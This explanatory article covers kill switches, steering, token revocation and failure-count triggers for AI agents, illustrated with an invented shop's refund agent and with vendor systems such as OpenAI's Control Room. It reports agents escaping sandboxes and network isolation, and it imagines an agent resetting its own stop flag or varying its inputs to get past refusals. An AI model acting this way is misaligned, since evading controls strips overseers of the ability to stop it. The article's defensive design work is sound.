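Operators have to decide which actions are worth a person's time. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri et al. measure the share of consequential actions that an agent can carry out securely without human approval, and design an agent that plans ahead to raise that share. On two security benchmarks, the agent needed less human approval and completed at least as many tasks. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark of when to interrupt background agents, models choose among letting the agent continue,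 showing its progress, asking for clarification, requesting approval and escalating. The models are instructed to involve a human only when an action carries a material risk, for example because it is costly, sensitive or hard to reverse.

Those criteria are sensible for office work but too broad for a refund agent. Every refund costs money and reaches someone outside the company, so an operator who applied the criteria literally might send all 15 requests an hour to staff. A dollar ceiling is a better way to sort requests. If one in ten exceeds it, staff will see about 36 a day and can check each one properly.

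### Steering the agent instead of stopping it

Steering means blocking a bad action and giving the agent a safe alternative, so that it can finish its task. Its best-known advocate is Check Point, a security company that argues a kill switch should be the last resort. According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, Check Point distinguishes two threats. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, for instance by feeding it malicious instructions, the agent should stop at once and automatically. Far more often, Check Point says, an agent goes too far in trying to finish its task. When it meets an obstacle, it may use a prohibited tool or fetch data without permission. In that case Check Point would compare each planned action with the original task, block the dangerous ones and suggest an alternative.

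In Check Point's own experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as they did with no defence. ETN gives no figures for either result and notes that the tests took place in a research setting, not on a commercial product. Check Point also has a commercial interest in these results, because it has launched a system for controlling agents while they run (Help Net Security, *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane*, 2026).

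*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's activity in database tables, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the agent's tool calls against written policies. When the agent violates a policy, the system gives it feedback on that specific problem to guide it towards a safe alternative. On the AgentDyn benchmark, agents steered this way completed more tasks than agents with no defence, and none of the attacks succeeded.

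For example, the invented shop could require that refunds always go to the card that paid for the order. If a customer's message persuades the agent to send a refund to a different account, the gate blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent then refunds the original card, and an honest customer gets the money without waiting for staff.

Blocking without such help loses useful work. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned guardrails on an agent that writes software, and in 55 of 300 runs the intervention prevented some harmless work that the agent could have completed. However, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studies a design in which one model predicts the consequences of an agent's next action, advises the agent and supplies a risk score to the gate. If the prediction is wrong, both the advice and the gate's decision can be wrong.

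I would expect steering to be weaker for refunds than these results suggest, since customers can exploit the feedback.

Aldridge and Krawciw similarly argue that fraudsters can probe any score that a fraud detection system exposes, or work it out from repeated approvals and refusals. A customer who sees how the agent changes its offer after each refusal could learn what to ask for next time. Steering is also little use against the runaway agent, because each of its $60 refunds looks acceptable.

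Operators can combine these responses in order of severity. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) proposes a guardrail that passes a tool call, blocks it or returns corrective feedback. The agent may revise its plan and retry a limited number of times. After that, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history. A shop could also trip the role-level switch if several such alerts arrive close together.

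### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

The invented shop might divide the authority as follows:

| Level | Who may stop it | Who may restore it |
|---|---|---|
| One action type | Any customer service employee, or a trigger | The manager of that role |
| One agent | Any employee who works with it, or a trigger | The manager of that role |
| One role | Any shift supervisor, or a trigger | The role's manager and an engineer, together |
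| Everything | Any director, or the engineer on call | A director and an engineer, together |

One person is enough for every stop in this table, while the two larger restarts take two. The reason is the difference in what a mistake costs. Suppose a supervisor suspects a fault in the refund agent, and getting a second signature would take ten minutes. If the fault is real, the wait costs $18,000 at $1,800 a minute. If it is not, an unnecessary half-hour stop delays about eight requests and costs perhaps $100 in staff time and goodwill. The supervisor should stop the agent whenever

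**chance of a real fault × $18,000 > chance of a false alarm × $100**

which is true once the chance of a real fault exceeds about 0.6%. A supervisor who thinks there is one chance in fifty should not wait for anyone.

By the same calculation, fewer people should be able to use the global switch. If a needless global stop costs $5,000 in missed work, the break-even chance rises to about 22%. Someone with a wider view of the business should make that decision, though it still doesn't require a committee.

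Restarting an agent too early does more harm than restarting it late. Ten more minutes of checking leaves two or three customers waiting, but restarting an agent that still has its fault resumes the loss of $1,800 a minute. The second person's job is to ask whether anyone has found and fixed the cause, because the manager whose team is handling refunds by hand has a strong reason to hope so.

RTS 6 has a similar imbalance. Its repetition limit shuts off a trading system automatically, but a designated staff member must re-enable the system. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function verifies the request and a designated individual authorises it.

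Wide access to the switch also creates risk. A disgruntled employee or an outsider with a stolen password could halt refunds on the busiest day of the year. RTS 6 requires firms to restrict the number of people with critical access to their systems and to monitor what they do. CrowdStrike's switch needs an authorised administrator and records every action, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. The shop's table limits the risk by letting many people use the small switches but only a few use the large one. Staff should also log in to the switch itself, because the agent that shut itself down for a stranger with a changed display name had only a name in a chat to check.

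If the agent runs on another company's platform, the vendor may also hold a switch. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to press it. The shop should settle this in the contract, along with how quickly the vendor must tell it about a stop. Otherwise, the shop's staff may spend an hour looking for a fault in their own systems.

### When refunds go wrong and pricing is healthy

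At 2:00 one afternoon, the invented shop's refund agent starts approving 30 refunds a minute. The shift supervisor sees an alert at 2:08. The pricing agent's changes and the supplier payments look normal.

She could block only the refund tool, but she does not know the cause, and the agent can also issue store credit. A global stop would end the loss, but it would leave suppliers unpaid and prices frozen. She chooses the role-level switch. She takes a minute to decide, and the stop takes another two minutes to work. By then the fault has lasted 11 minutes and cost $19,800. If the shop had required a second signature that took ten minutes, the loss would have been $37,800.

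Her choice depends on preparation. The refund agent has its own key at the payment provider, so the checkout stays open. Refund requests go into a queue that staff can work through by hand. If the role stays off for four hours, about 60 requests will arrive, and staff will need five hours to handle them at five minutes each.

Without the list of dependencies, the supervisor would have missed that the pricing agent reads the refund records and marks down products that customers often return. The refund agent approved 330 refunds in those 11 minutes, when about two would be normal. At its next update, the pricing agent, though working correctly, would treat those refunds as a sign that the products were unpopular and start cutting prices. The supervisor therefore also blocks one action type in the pricing role, price cuts, until staff have removed the false refunds from the records. The pricing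 agent can still raise prices, and the payments agent runs as usual.

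## How does a stop order take effect, and how fast?

The supervisor's stop order took two minutes to work, and the refund agent gave away another $3,600 in that time. Suppose she spent 90 seconds logging in to the switch, choosing the refund role and confirming her choice. The switch then took five seconds to record the order, and the policy gate took up to five more to pick it up. For the last 20 seconds, the payment provider was still receiving queued refunds that the gate had already let through. An automatic trigger would have eliminated the first 90 seconds and saved $2,700, while a faster gate would have saved $150 at most.

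Powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch, so companies are trying out layers of defences, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A small refund agent is also spread across several systems. Its model probably runs on another company's servers and its program on the shop's, and a payment provider sends the money. A stop order can act at any of these points, but stopping only one leaves part of the system running.

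### Six places to stop a refund

| Where the stop acts | What it blocks | What can survive it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy gate, which reads a stop flag before each tool call | Every tool call that goes through the gate | Calls that take another route; a second copy of the gate that still holds the old flag | Seconds, or almost none if the gate reads the flag afresh each time |
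| The agent's credential | New tokens, and requests to systems that check for revocation | Tokens the agent already holds; sub-agents with credentials of their own | Up to the remaining life of a token |
| The agent's access to the model | New decisions by the model | Refunds the model has already approved; scheduled jobs that don't use the model; a second route to a model | Seconds |
| The agent's process | One running program | A restarted program; sub-agents; a second copy on another server | Seconds |
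| The queue of outgoing refunds | Refunds waiting to go out | Refunds that bypass the queue; the whole queue, once somebody unfreezes it | Seconds |
| The payment provider | All refunds from the blocked key | Store credit, discount codes and price changes; refunds sent with another key | Seconds if staff can disable the key themselves, much longer if they have to phone |

Scheduled jobs are easy to forget. If the refund agent has scheduled 200 refunds for six o'clock, ending its process at 2:11 does not cancel them, and another $12,000 goes out that evening. Stopping a running task and preventing the next one from starting are usually separate settings, so staff need to change both.

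Most programs retry a failed request in case the failure is temporary. If the gate returns an ordinary error for a blocked refund, the agent's program may keep retrying for hours and succeed as soon as staff restore the role. The gate should return a final refusal instead, and staff should clear out the waiting requests before they restart anything. They should also clear out a frozen queue, which holds good and bad refunds in the order they arrived.

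A cached permission, which is a stored answer about whether an agent may do something, can also remain in effect after a stop order. If the shop's refund software checked at 2:10 whether the agent could issue refunds and keeps the answer for ten minutes, it will continue accepting the agent's refunds until 2:20.

For the invented shop, the best first step is to set the flag at the policy gate, which works within seconds and lets the agent keep answering customers. A good second step is to disable the refund key at the payment provider, which also blocks refunds that bypass the gate. Ending the process is less useful because it may destroy the agent's record of what it was doing, which staff will need to sort out half-finished refunds.

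### Why a revoked token can keep working

An access token is a piece of text that an authorization server issues to an agent and that the agent presents with each request. It usually contains the agent's identity, a list of what the agent may do and an expiry time. The server adds a digital signature.

The system that receives the token can check it offline. It uses the issuer's public key, which it already holds, to confirm that the issuer signed the token and that nobody has altered it since. Then it compares the expiry time with its own clock. If both checks pass, it accepts the request. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But the revocation exists only in the issuer's records, which the receiving system doesn't check, and nobody can change the expiry time in a token the agent already holds, so the system keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires.

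Suppose the invented shop has a refund service, a program that holds the payment provider's key and sends the refunds. It checks the agent's tokens offline, and each token lasts 60 minutes. An agent that renewed its token just before the revocation can keep issuing refunds for nearly an hour, which at $1,800 a minute comes to as much as $108,000. If the revocation comes at a random moment, the token will have half an hour left on average, and the average loss will be about $54,000. A gate that refreshes its flag every five seconds lets through about $150 at most.

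Okta's kill switch has this gap, according to its support page. An administrator has to disable the agent's record and the application and authorization server linked to it. After that the agent can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. An administrator in a hurry could easily disable all three and wrongly believe the agent is off. If the receiving system checks tokens offline, it will accept even revoked tokens until they expire. Disabling the authorization server will also cut off any other agents that share it as their tokens run out.

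Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it tells customers who need to respond in near real time to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff to follow.

The simplest remedy is to make tokens expire sooner. With five-minute tokens, the most the shop could lose after revocation falls to $9,000, but the agent has to renew its token 12 times an hour instead of once. The refund service could also check every token with the issuer, which removes nearly all the delay but halts refunds whenever the issuer is unavailable. Or it could keep checking signatures offline and then compare the agent's identity with a short list of blocked agents. It would refuse any agent on the list, even one with a valid token, but the list has to reach every system that accepts the token.

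### Switches that cut off the model

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a blocklist of this kind, placed between the agent and its language model. One policy monitors the agent's traffic and flags risky behaviour. After a person reviews the flag and decides to quarantine the agent, a separate policy blocks it. Both policies read the agent's identity from its token, which another policy has already validated.

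Administrators can make set-up mistakes that nobody would notice until an emergency. They have to tell both the detection policy and the blocking policy which part of the token identifies the agent. If the two settings differ, the blocking policy may not block the agent that the detection policy flags. Administrators can also enter the names of agents to block, but each name has to match character for character. A detection policy without rules forwards every request and detects nothing.

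The built-in detectors look for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra permissions, and prompt injection (malicious instructions in material the agent reads). None of them counts refunds, so the invented shop would have to write its own rule. It should also shorten the waiting time before a repeat alert about the same problem with the same agent, which is an hour by default and can be set as low as 60 seconds. With the default, if staff missed the first alert about the runaway refund agent, it would issue another $108,000 in refunds before the next one.

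CrowdStrike, a large security company, launched its own switch on 3 November 2026. According to its press release, the switch is available immediately and lets a defender terminate a rogue agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. However, CrowdStrike also says in the release that the product stops an agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The endpoint is the computer on which the agent runs.

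The part of CrowdStrike's kill switch that works now is narrower than the opening of the press release suggests. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it blocks an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or another company's. Controls on endpoints, cloud systems and identities are still in development, and CrowdStrike has given no date for when it will be able to end an agent's process on the endpoint. In the summary of a blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) promises quick control over model access and a foundation for wider containment, which is a more modest claim than the press release makes.

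How much this protects a shop depends on where the fault is. If the model has been deceived and decides on each refund separately, cutting it off ends the refunds within seconds. But if the model has approved 400 refunds in a single tool call, the agent's program can keep issuing them after the model is cut off. At 30 a minute, all 400 refunds, worth $24,000, go out in about 13 minutes. If the fault is a loop in the program that keeps repeating an old tool call, blocking the model won't stop it because the model isn't involved. A shop that buys one of these products still needs a way to stop refunds between the agent and the payment system.

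### What OpenAI's 35 seconds cover

OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on 9 November 2026, describes a central system the company has built that tracks its own research jobs and stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Control Room gives each job an identification number when the job starts. The job sends this number with every request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The engines then reject that job's requests for any model, while other jobs continue.

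Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the 35-second delay is a maximum, caused by a caching layer that OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests. The cache stores recent answers so that engines don't have to check permissions every time, so an engine may act on a permission that dates from just before the stop. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

In the invented shop, a 35-second delay would cost $1,050. But the shop doesn't need a cache, because even the runaway agent sends only one refund every two seconds, and the gate can easily read the flag before each one.

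The figure leaves out the time it takes to detect a problem and decide what to do, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes. Those earlier steps went wrong at OpenAI in September 2026, when an agent in training got around weak filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and after confusion over whether to stop it, somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

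If the invented shop took two and a half hours to act on an alert about its refund agent, it would lose $270,000, and a 35-second shutdown would add less than half a percent to that. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that OpenAI now lets the monitoring model stop an experiment without waiting for a person if the case is serious enough. That change is probably more valuable than a faster shutdown.

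Control Room also stops only the model's output. CIOL points out that the research job's own program may keep running after the stop. That may not matter much for an experiment, but a refund program that kept running could still send refunds that had already been approved.

A shop whose agent runs on an OpenAI model cannot count on the 35 seconds either. Clubic reports that Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the API, which other companies' programs use to access the models. OpenAI has separate means of taking those models down. No independent body has published a test of the 35-second figure. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

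### When the switch cannot be reached

The policy gate may be unable to read the stop flag, for example because the database that holds it has crashed. A gate that then refuses all actions is said to fail closed, while one that allows them fails open. Control Room fails closed. When it is down, whether from a bug or sabotage, OpenAI rejects every request to the research models it covers until the service is back. This delays research but doesn't leave any customers without an answer.

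For refunds, suppose the flag is unreachable for an hour. If the invented shop's gate fails closed, about 15 requests go to staff, which costs perhaps $200 in staff time and goodwill. If it fails open and the agent develops its fault during that hour, the shop loses $108,000. Failing closed is cheaper whenever

**chance of a fault during the outage × $108,000 > $200**

which is true once the chance exceeds about 0.2%. In an ordinary hour the chance may well be lower than that. But an hour in which the switch has failed is not an ordinary hour, because the same bad update may have damaged both the agent and the switch, or somebody may have disabled the switch on purpose.

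The balance changes if the gate has a rate limit that works without the flag. At one $60 refund a minute, an hour-long fault costs $3,600, and the break-even chance rises to about 6%. A shop with that limit could reasonably allow small refunds during a short outage.

For price changes, failing closed means every price stays where it is. This is usually harmless for an hour or two, but it also keeps any wrong price the agent has just set, and a sale price may outlast the sale. The gate should therefore block new prices from the agent but let staff restore an earlier one, and ordinary software outside the agent should end sales on time. Failing open keeps prices up to date, but an agent that nobody can stop could then reprice the whole catalogue.

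The case for failing closed is clearest for supplier payments. Paying a $20,000 invoice a day late might cost a $200 fee, while paying it twice could cost $20,000 if the supplier won't return the money. Staff can also pay urgent invoices themselves on the bank's website, so most outages wouldn't even lead to a late fee.

A gate that stores its flag between readings can fail open by accident. If the database crashes while the stored flag reads "run", the gate may keep using that value indefinitely, and nobody can stop the agent through it. The stored flag therefore needs an expiry time. In the invented shop, the gate tries to read the flag every five seconds and refuses all refunds if its last successful reading is more than 15 seconds old. With this margin, customers don't notice a brief network problem. If a supervisor trips the switch just as the database crashes, the shop loses at most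 about $450 before the gate closes.

### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

OpenAI chose not to rely on the code of individual research jobs to stop them. Raj reports that many people write that code and change it often, but that the jobs reach a model through only a few, fairly uniform routes. A check on those routes still works when an experiment's code is broken. A shop's refund agent also changes often, as staff adjust its instructions and tools. If the stop check is part of the same program, one careless edit could both cause a fault and disable the stop.

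Even after the check is moved elsewhere, it can fail if the agent can still alter it. If the stop flag is in the same database as the refund records and the agent's credential can edit both, an agent that finds its refunds blocked might treat the flag as an error and set it back to "run". The shutdown experiments that Perez reviewed suggest that an agent could do this without malice.

The agent's credential should therefore not let it change the flag, the gate's code and settings, the list of blocked agents or the logs. The agent also should not be able to issue credentials or start new copies of itself. Putting the switch on separate servers and accounts is safer than setting careful permissions on shared ones, because shared systems give a capable agent more ways to get around its controls. In July 2026, according to CIOL, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests exploited weaknesses in shared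 research infrastructure to get around their isolation from the internet and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A shop's refund agent is unlikely to try anything so elaborate, but it reads messages from strangers who may want it to bypass its controls.

The gate also needs a reliable way to identify the calling agent. If it accepts whatever name the agent gives, a blocked agent, or a sub-agent that makes up a new name, can get through. MuleSoft handles this by having customers register each agent with the company's identity system and validate every token before either of its policies reads the name.

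Staff need to be able to reach the switch when other systems have failed. If they log in through the same account system as the agents, an outage there locks out the supervisor, while an agent whose token the refund service checks offline can keep issuing refunds. The shop should keep a second way in, such as a separate login at the payment provider that lets an authorised employee disable the refund key. The agent must not have access to that login.

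Even a well-protected gate cannot stop refunds that bypass it. OpenAI continuously sweeps its infrastructure for inference engines started without Control Room, whether by mistake or on purpose. The invented shop can similarly compare the payment provider's list of refunds with the gate's log every few minutes. Any agent refund that appears only on the provider's list bypassed the gate. After tripping the switch, staff can make the same comparison to check whether refunds have stopped.

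## When should repeated authentication failures stop an agent?

After staff revoke the refund agent's key, the payment provider rejects every refund the agent sends. Rejections that begin when nobody has stopped the agent may be the first sign of a fault or an attack. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends watching agents' calls for repeated permission denials. A rejected refund moves no money, but the same agent may be sending other requests that succeed, so rejections are worth counting.

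### Three failures that look alike in a log

A shop's logs may put three different events under "access denied".

In the first case, another system rejects the agent's credential. Usually the key has expired or a faulty update installed the wrong one, and an engineer replaces the key or rolls back the update. Less often, somebody is trying out a stolen or outdated copy. The shop should then revoke the key, issue a new one and find out how the old one leaked. Rejected requests are probably harmless if they start when the key expires and come from the shop's own server, but not if they come from an unfamiliar server.

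In the second, the system accepts the credential but refuses the action because the agent lacks permission. The shop may have forgotten to grant that permission, or the agent may be stepping outside its role because a message misled it or it is improvising. Staff should stop the agent until somebody has read what led to the attempt. Most web systems return the code 401 for a rejected credential and 403 for a refused action, so software can usually separate the two.

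The third kind of failure occurs when someone asks the agent for a refund or a new delivery address and then fails the customer identity check. Customers often mistype codes, but repeated failures may mean someone is trying to take over the account. The agent is working properly, so the shop should restrict the customer's account and keep the agent running.

Microsoft's service for monitoring agents' identities also has separate warnings for agents that try to reach resources they have no permission for, sign in unusually often, or sign in on behalf of a user whose own account looks risky. Microsoft says a failed access attempt can mean that an attacker is reusing an agent's token. However, all these detections currently run "offline" rather than during sign-in, so a shop that could be losing $1,800 a minute also needs a counter at its own policy gate. Microsoft also notes in its deployment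 guidance that detection doesn't enforce anything without a blocking policy.

### Official limits on failed logins

The best-known limits are in SP 800-63B, the authentication volume of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It allows at most 100 consecutive failures with one login method on one account. The system must then disable that method, and the user has to register it again. Users get at most ten tries at a PIN that unlocks a key stored on a device. After five failed fingerprint or face attempts, or ten if the system can detect fakes such as photographs, the system must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds.

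NIST chose a limit of 100 failed attempts by weighing the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of recovering a locked account. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses succeed about once in 10,000 attacks. The figure is a maximum, and other limits are much stricter. A US defence rule for Microsoft's login system, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), locks an account for at least 15 minutes after three failures within 15 minutes. Microsoft's own default locks an account for one minute after the eleventh failure and for longer after later failures.

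These rules work well for the shop's customers with little change. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* prohibits resetting the count of failures when a new code is issued. This matters especially when an agent sends the codes, because an attacker could otherwise make four guesses, ask the refund agent for a new code, and repeat this indefinitely. The shop should also limit how many approval prompts the agent can send to a customer's phone, because people who receive many sometimes approve one just to make them stop.

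### Why rules for people fit software only partly

NIST states that its current digital identity guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication or software that uses an interface on a person's behalf. According to its *Change Log*, NIST renamed the previous edition partly so that later revisions could cover machines. Hilbig and Kupris (2024) have proposed extending the guidelines to devices. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo predicts that software agents acting for people will need new controls, and says that multifactor authentication is very different for a machine.

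Limits on failed logins by people mainly guard against guessing. An agent doesn't type its key from memory, and nobody can realistically guess a long random one. If the provider rejects the key once because it has expired, another 99 rejections add no information. An agent can also trigger them much faster than a person could.

Short-lived tokens make benign failures more common. With five-minute tokens, an agent renews its token 288 times a day. If one renewal in a thousand fails, each agent has a failure about every three and a half days. A trigger that stopped the agent after every failure would soon annoy people.

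Resetting the count after a success is a bigger problem. NIST recommends it for logins, where it makes sense because someone who enters the right password has shown that they know it. But a refund agent makes permitted calls all day. If each one reset the count, the agent could try a forbidden tool four times, look up an order, and try four more times without reaching a limit of five.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, counts blocked actions in its auto mode, where a classifier screens actions for danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that most of the user's own permission rules still apply first. According to documentation on Arantic's site, auto mode pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, and the agent must then ask a person before each action. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but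 the limit of 20 can still pause an agent that mixes blocked actions with allowed ones.

### A working trigger

The invented shop could start with these rules, but it should adjust the numbers once it knows how often healthy agents fail authentication.

| What fails | What counts as one failure | Limit | What resets the count | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's credential | All rejections of one key for the same reason | One failure that lasts a minute, per key | The key works again | Pause calls that use the key and alert an engineer |
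| The agent's permission | One refused tool call; exact repeats of it don't add to the count | Five in an hour, per agent | Time, or a person who has read the log | Stop that agent |
| A customer's identity check | One wrong code or answer | Five in a row, per customer account | The customer passes the check; a new code does not count | Block account changes for 15 minutes, and for longer if it happens again |

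The second column keeps retries from inflating the count. Microsoft's login system does something similar for people by remembering the last three wrong passwords and not counting the same one again. The shop's gate can compare the agent, tool and inputs of each refused call with those of earlier calls. If all three match, the agent's program is probably retrying, and the count stays the same. If the inputs have changed, the model has probably made a new decision. A model that asks to cut a lamp's price to $6, then to $10, then by 90% is trying to get past the refusal, so each of those calls should count.

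The limits should also differ between roles. A late supplier payment costs far less than a wrong one, so one refused attempt to add a new bank account could be enough to stop the payments agent.

The counts should come from the logs of the gate and the payment provider, which the agent can't edit. Official advice may not direct a shop to those logs. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026. It recommends monitoring the model, the program around it, the host computer and the network, but he says it omits identities and tokens, the layer through which a deployed agent acts. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so the gap may matter less to them than to a shop.

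### 360 rejections against five

If a refund agent's key at the payment provider expires while 12 approved refunds are waiting, and the agent's program retries each one every two seconds, the provider will reject 360 requests in the first minute. A trigger set at NIST's limit of 100 failed attempts would trip after about 17 seconds.

Stopping the agent would achieve very little. The provider is already refusing all the agent's refunds, and the agent can still answer customers and look up orders. Under the rules above, the 360 rejections count as one failure. After a minute, the gate pauses calls that use the key and alerts an engineer, who installs a new key. The program should then test it with a single refund before releasing the other 11.

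At 2:00 that afternoon, the refund agent tries five times in ten minutes to use the pricing tool, with different inputs each time. The gate refuses every call, so no price changes and the shop has lost nothing. But this agent's credential still works, so it can still do everything it has permission to do. If a customer's message led it to try to change prices, the same message may also lead it to approve refunds nobody is owed.

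Failed tool calls could also reveal an attack early. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack.

The cost of a stop is small by comparison. With a $200 cap and a limit of one refund a minute, a hijacked agent could pay out up to $12,000 in an hour. Suppose the shop runs four copies of the refund agent, so that the other three can take over, and it costs $20 in staff time to read the conversation. Stopping the copy is worthwhile whenever

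**chance that the agent is compromised × $12,000 > $20**

which is true once the chance exceeds about 0.2%. Five attempts to use another role's tool are surely stronger evidence than that. The key that expired in the morning could lose the shop nothing at the provider, however many times the provider rejected it.

The five attempts may still have an innocent explanation. Perhaps an update added the pricing tool to the refund agent's tool list by mistake, and the agent tried to use it to match a competitor's price for a customer. The shop can reduce this ambiguity by checking that each agent's list contains only the tools its role may use. An attempt to use an unlisted tool is then much less likely to be innocent.

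### Can an outsider trip the switch on purpose?

A trigger that counts failures gives outsiders a way to stop the business. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, a copy of a NIST security requirement, explains that automatic lockouts for ordinary logins are mostly temporary because of the potential for denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable. *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, from an older edition of a checklist by the software security group OWASP, names account lockout attacks as a threat alongside password guessing.

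Suppose the shop stopped the whole refund role after 50 failed identity checks in ten minutes. An attacker with a simple script could produce those in seconds, at almost no cost. Staff would have to process refunds by hand until somebody restored the role, and the attacker could repeat the attack the next day. After a few such days, staff might raise the limit or switch the trigger off, which could be what the attacker wanted.

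The first defence is to count each failure against the identity that caused it. Failed checks count against the customer's account, so an outsider can at most restrict that account for a while. The shop can still allow refunds to the card that paid for the order, since a thief gains little from those. Requests that use the refund agent's name with a made-up token should count against the sender's internet address, because the gate can't verify that they came from the agent. NIST also suggests a test that screens out bots, and waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as an account nears its limit on failed attempts.

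Counting failures per account can miss an attacker who spreads guesses across many accounts. Five guesses at a six-digit code on each of 10,000 accounts give about a 5% chance of getting into at least one, without any account exceeding its limit. The shop therefore also needs to count failures across all accounts. A high total should bring up the bot test for everyone and alert staff, but it shouldn't stop the refund agent.

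Refused tool calls are harder to defend as a shutdown trigger, because an outsider can cause them by writing to the agent. David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. If five refused calls stop one copy of the refund agent, an attacker could shut down the whole role by sending the same message to each of the four copies. The shop can respond by closing the conversation, keeping the stopped copy for staff to examine, and starting a replacement that has not received the message. If the replacement makes the same forbidden calls while serving other customers, the cause is probably in the shared instructions or the model. The shop can also make the attack harder to repeat by limiting refund conversations to logged-in customers with a real order.

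A trigger should stop the whole role only when there is a second signal that an outsider can't produce by sending messages. Refusals in several copies are not enough, for the reason just given. Refusals that begin within minutes of an update, or use of the agent's credential from an unfamiliar server, would be better evidence.

Waiting for a second signal costs money if the fault is real. With the $200 cap and the limit of one refund a minute across the role, a ten-minute wait costs at most $2,000. Without those limits, the runaway agent would pay out $18,000 in the same time, so a shop that lacks them should stop the role on weaker evidence and accept more false trips. In either case, a shift supervisor doesn't need to wait for a second signal before stopping the role, because an outsider can't control a supervisor with a script.

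## When should a burst of refunds or payments stop an agent?

An agent with a valid key and the right permissions can empty a business's accounts without a single rejected request. The invented shop's runaway refund agent never fails a login while it approves 30 refunds a minute, so the shop has to track how much money is going out and set a limit.

In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer on Shopify's forum planned three safeguards for such an agent: a cap of $200 or the order's value on each refund, an automatic pause after a streak of errors, and a receipt for every action. The plan has no limit on total refunds, so it would not stop the runaway agent. Each $60 refund would pass under the cap without causing an error, and the receipts would only record the $72,000 loss.

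### What to measure

| Measure | Normal level in the invented shop | What it can catch | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of refunds | 2 every ten minutes | A loop that repeats ordinary refunds | A product recall |
| Total value | $720 an hour | A modest number of large refunds | Returns of one expensive product |
| Approval rate | 12 of 15 requests, or 80% | An agent that has stopped refusing | A faulty batch, where nearly every claim is sound |
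| Refunds as a share of sales | $720 against $9,000, or 8% | A rise that outpaces the growth of the business | Returns after Christmas, when sales have fallen |
| Repeated recipients | Few customers with two refunds in a month | One large claim split into small ones | A customer who returns several items from one order |
| New payees | One or two new supplier accounts a month | Payments redirected to a fraudster | A new supplier |

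The number and total value of refunds or payments need separate limits. An agent that approves five $190 refunds every ten minutes pays out $5,700 an hour, about eight times the normal amount, even though five refunds in ten minutes is not unusual.

The approval rate can reveal a fault that barely changes the number of refunds. Suppose an agent receives 15 refund requests an hour and normally approves 80% of them. If an update makes it approve every request, refunds rise only from 12 an hour to 15, which looks like a slightly busy day. But if one decision doesn't affect the next, a working agent would approve 50 requests in a row less than once every two years. The faulty agent would do so in 3 hours and 20 minutes, after paying about $600 in refunds that it would normally have refused.

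Refunds lag behind sales by days or weeks, so the shop should compare refunds with sales from the period when customers bought the goods. Otherwise the refund rate will look too high every January, when customers return what they bought in December.

### Why a cap needs a rolling total beside it

A customer can get around the $200 cap on a $900 refund by asking for $180 five times. A rolling total adds up all refunds over a recent period, such as the last 30 days, and a limit of $300 per customer in that period would block the second $180 refund. The shop should also keep totals per card and per delivery address, because a customer can open another account in a minute.

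The total should cover a rolling period rather than a calendar day. If a $10,000 limit resets at midnight, a faulty agent could pay out $10,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $10,000 at 12:10 a.m.

Simultaneous requests can also get past a limit on the total. Suppose the refund role has $100 left under its hourly limit and four copies of the agent each propose a $90 refund at the same moment. If the gate checks all four before it records any, it approves them all and $360 goes out. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by AI agents, prevents this by checking the rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals and reserving the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The totals include outstanding reservations.

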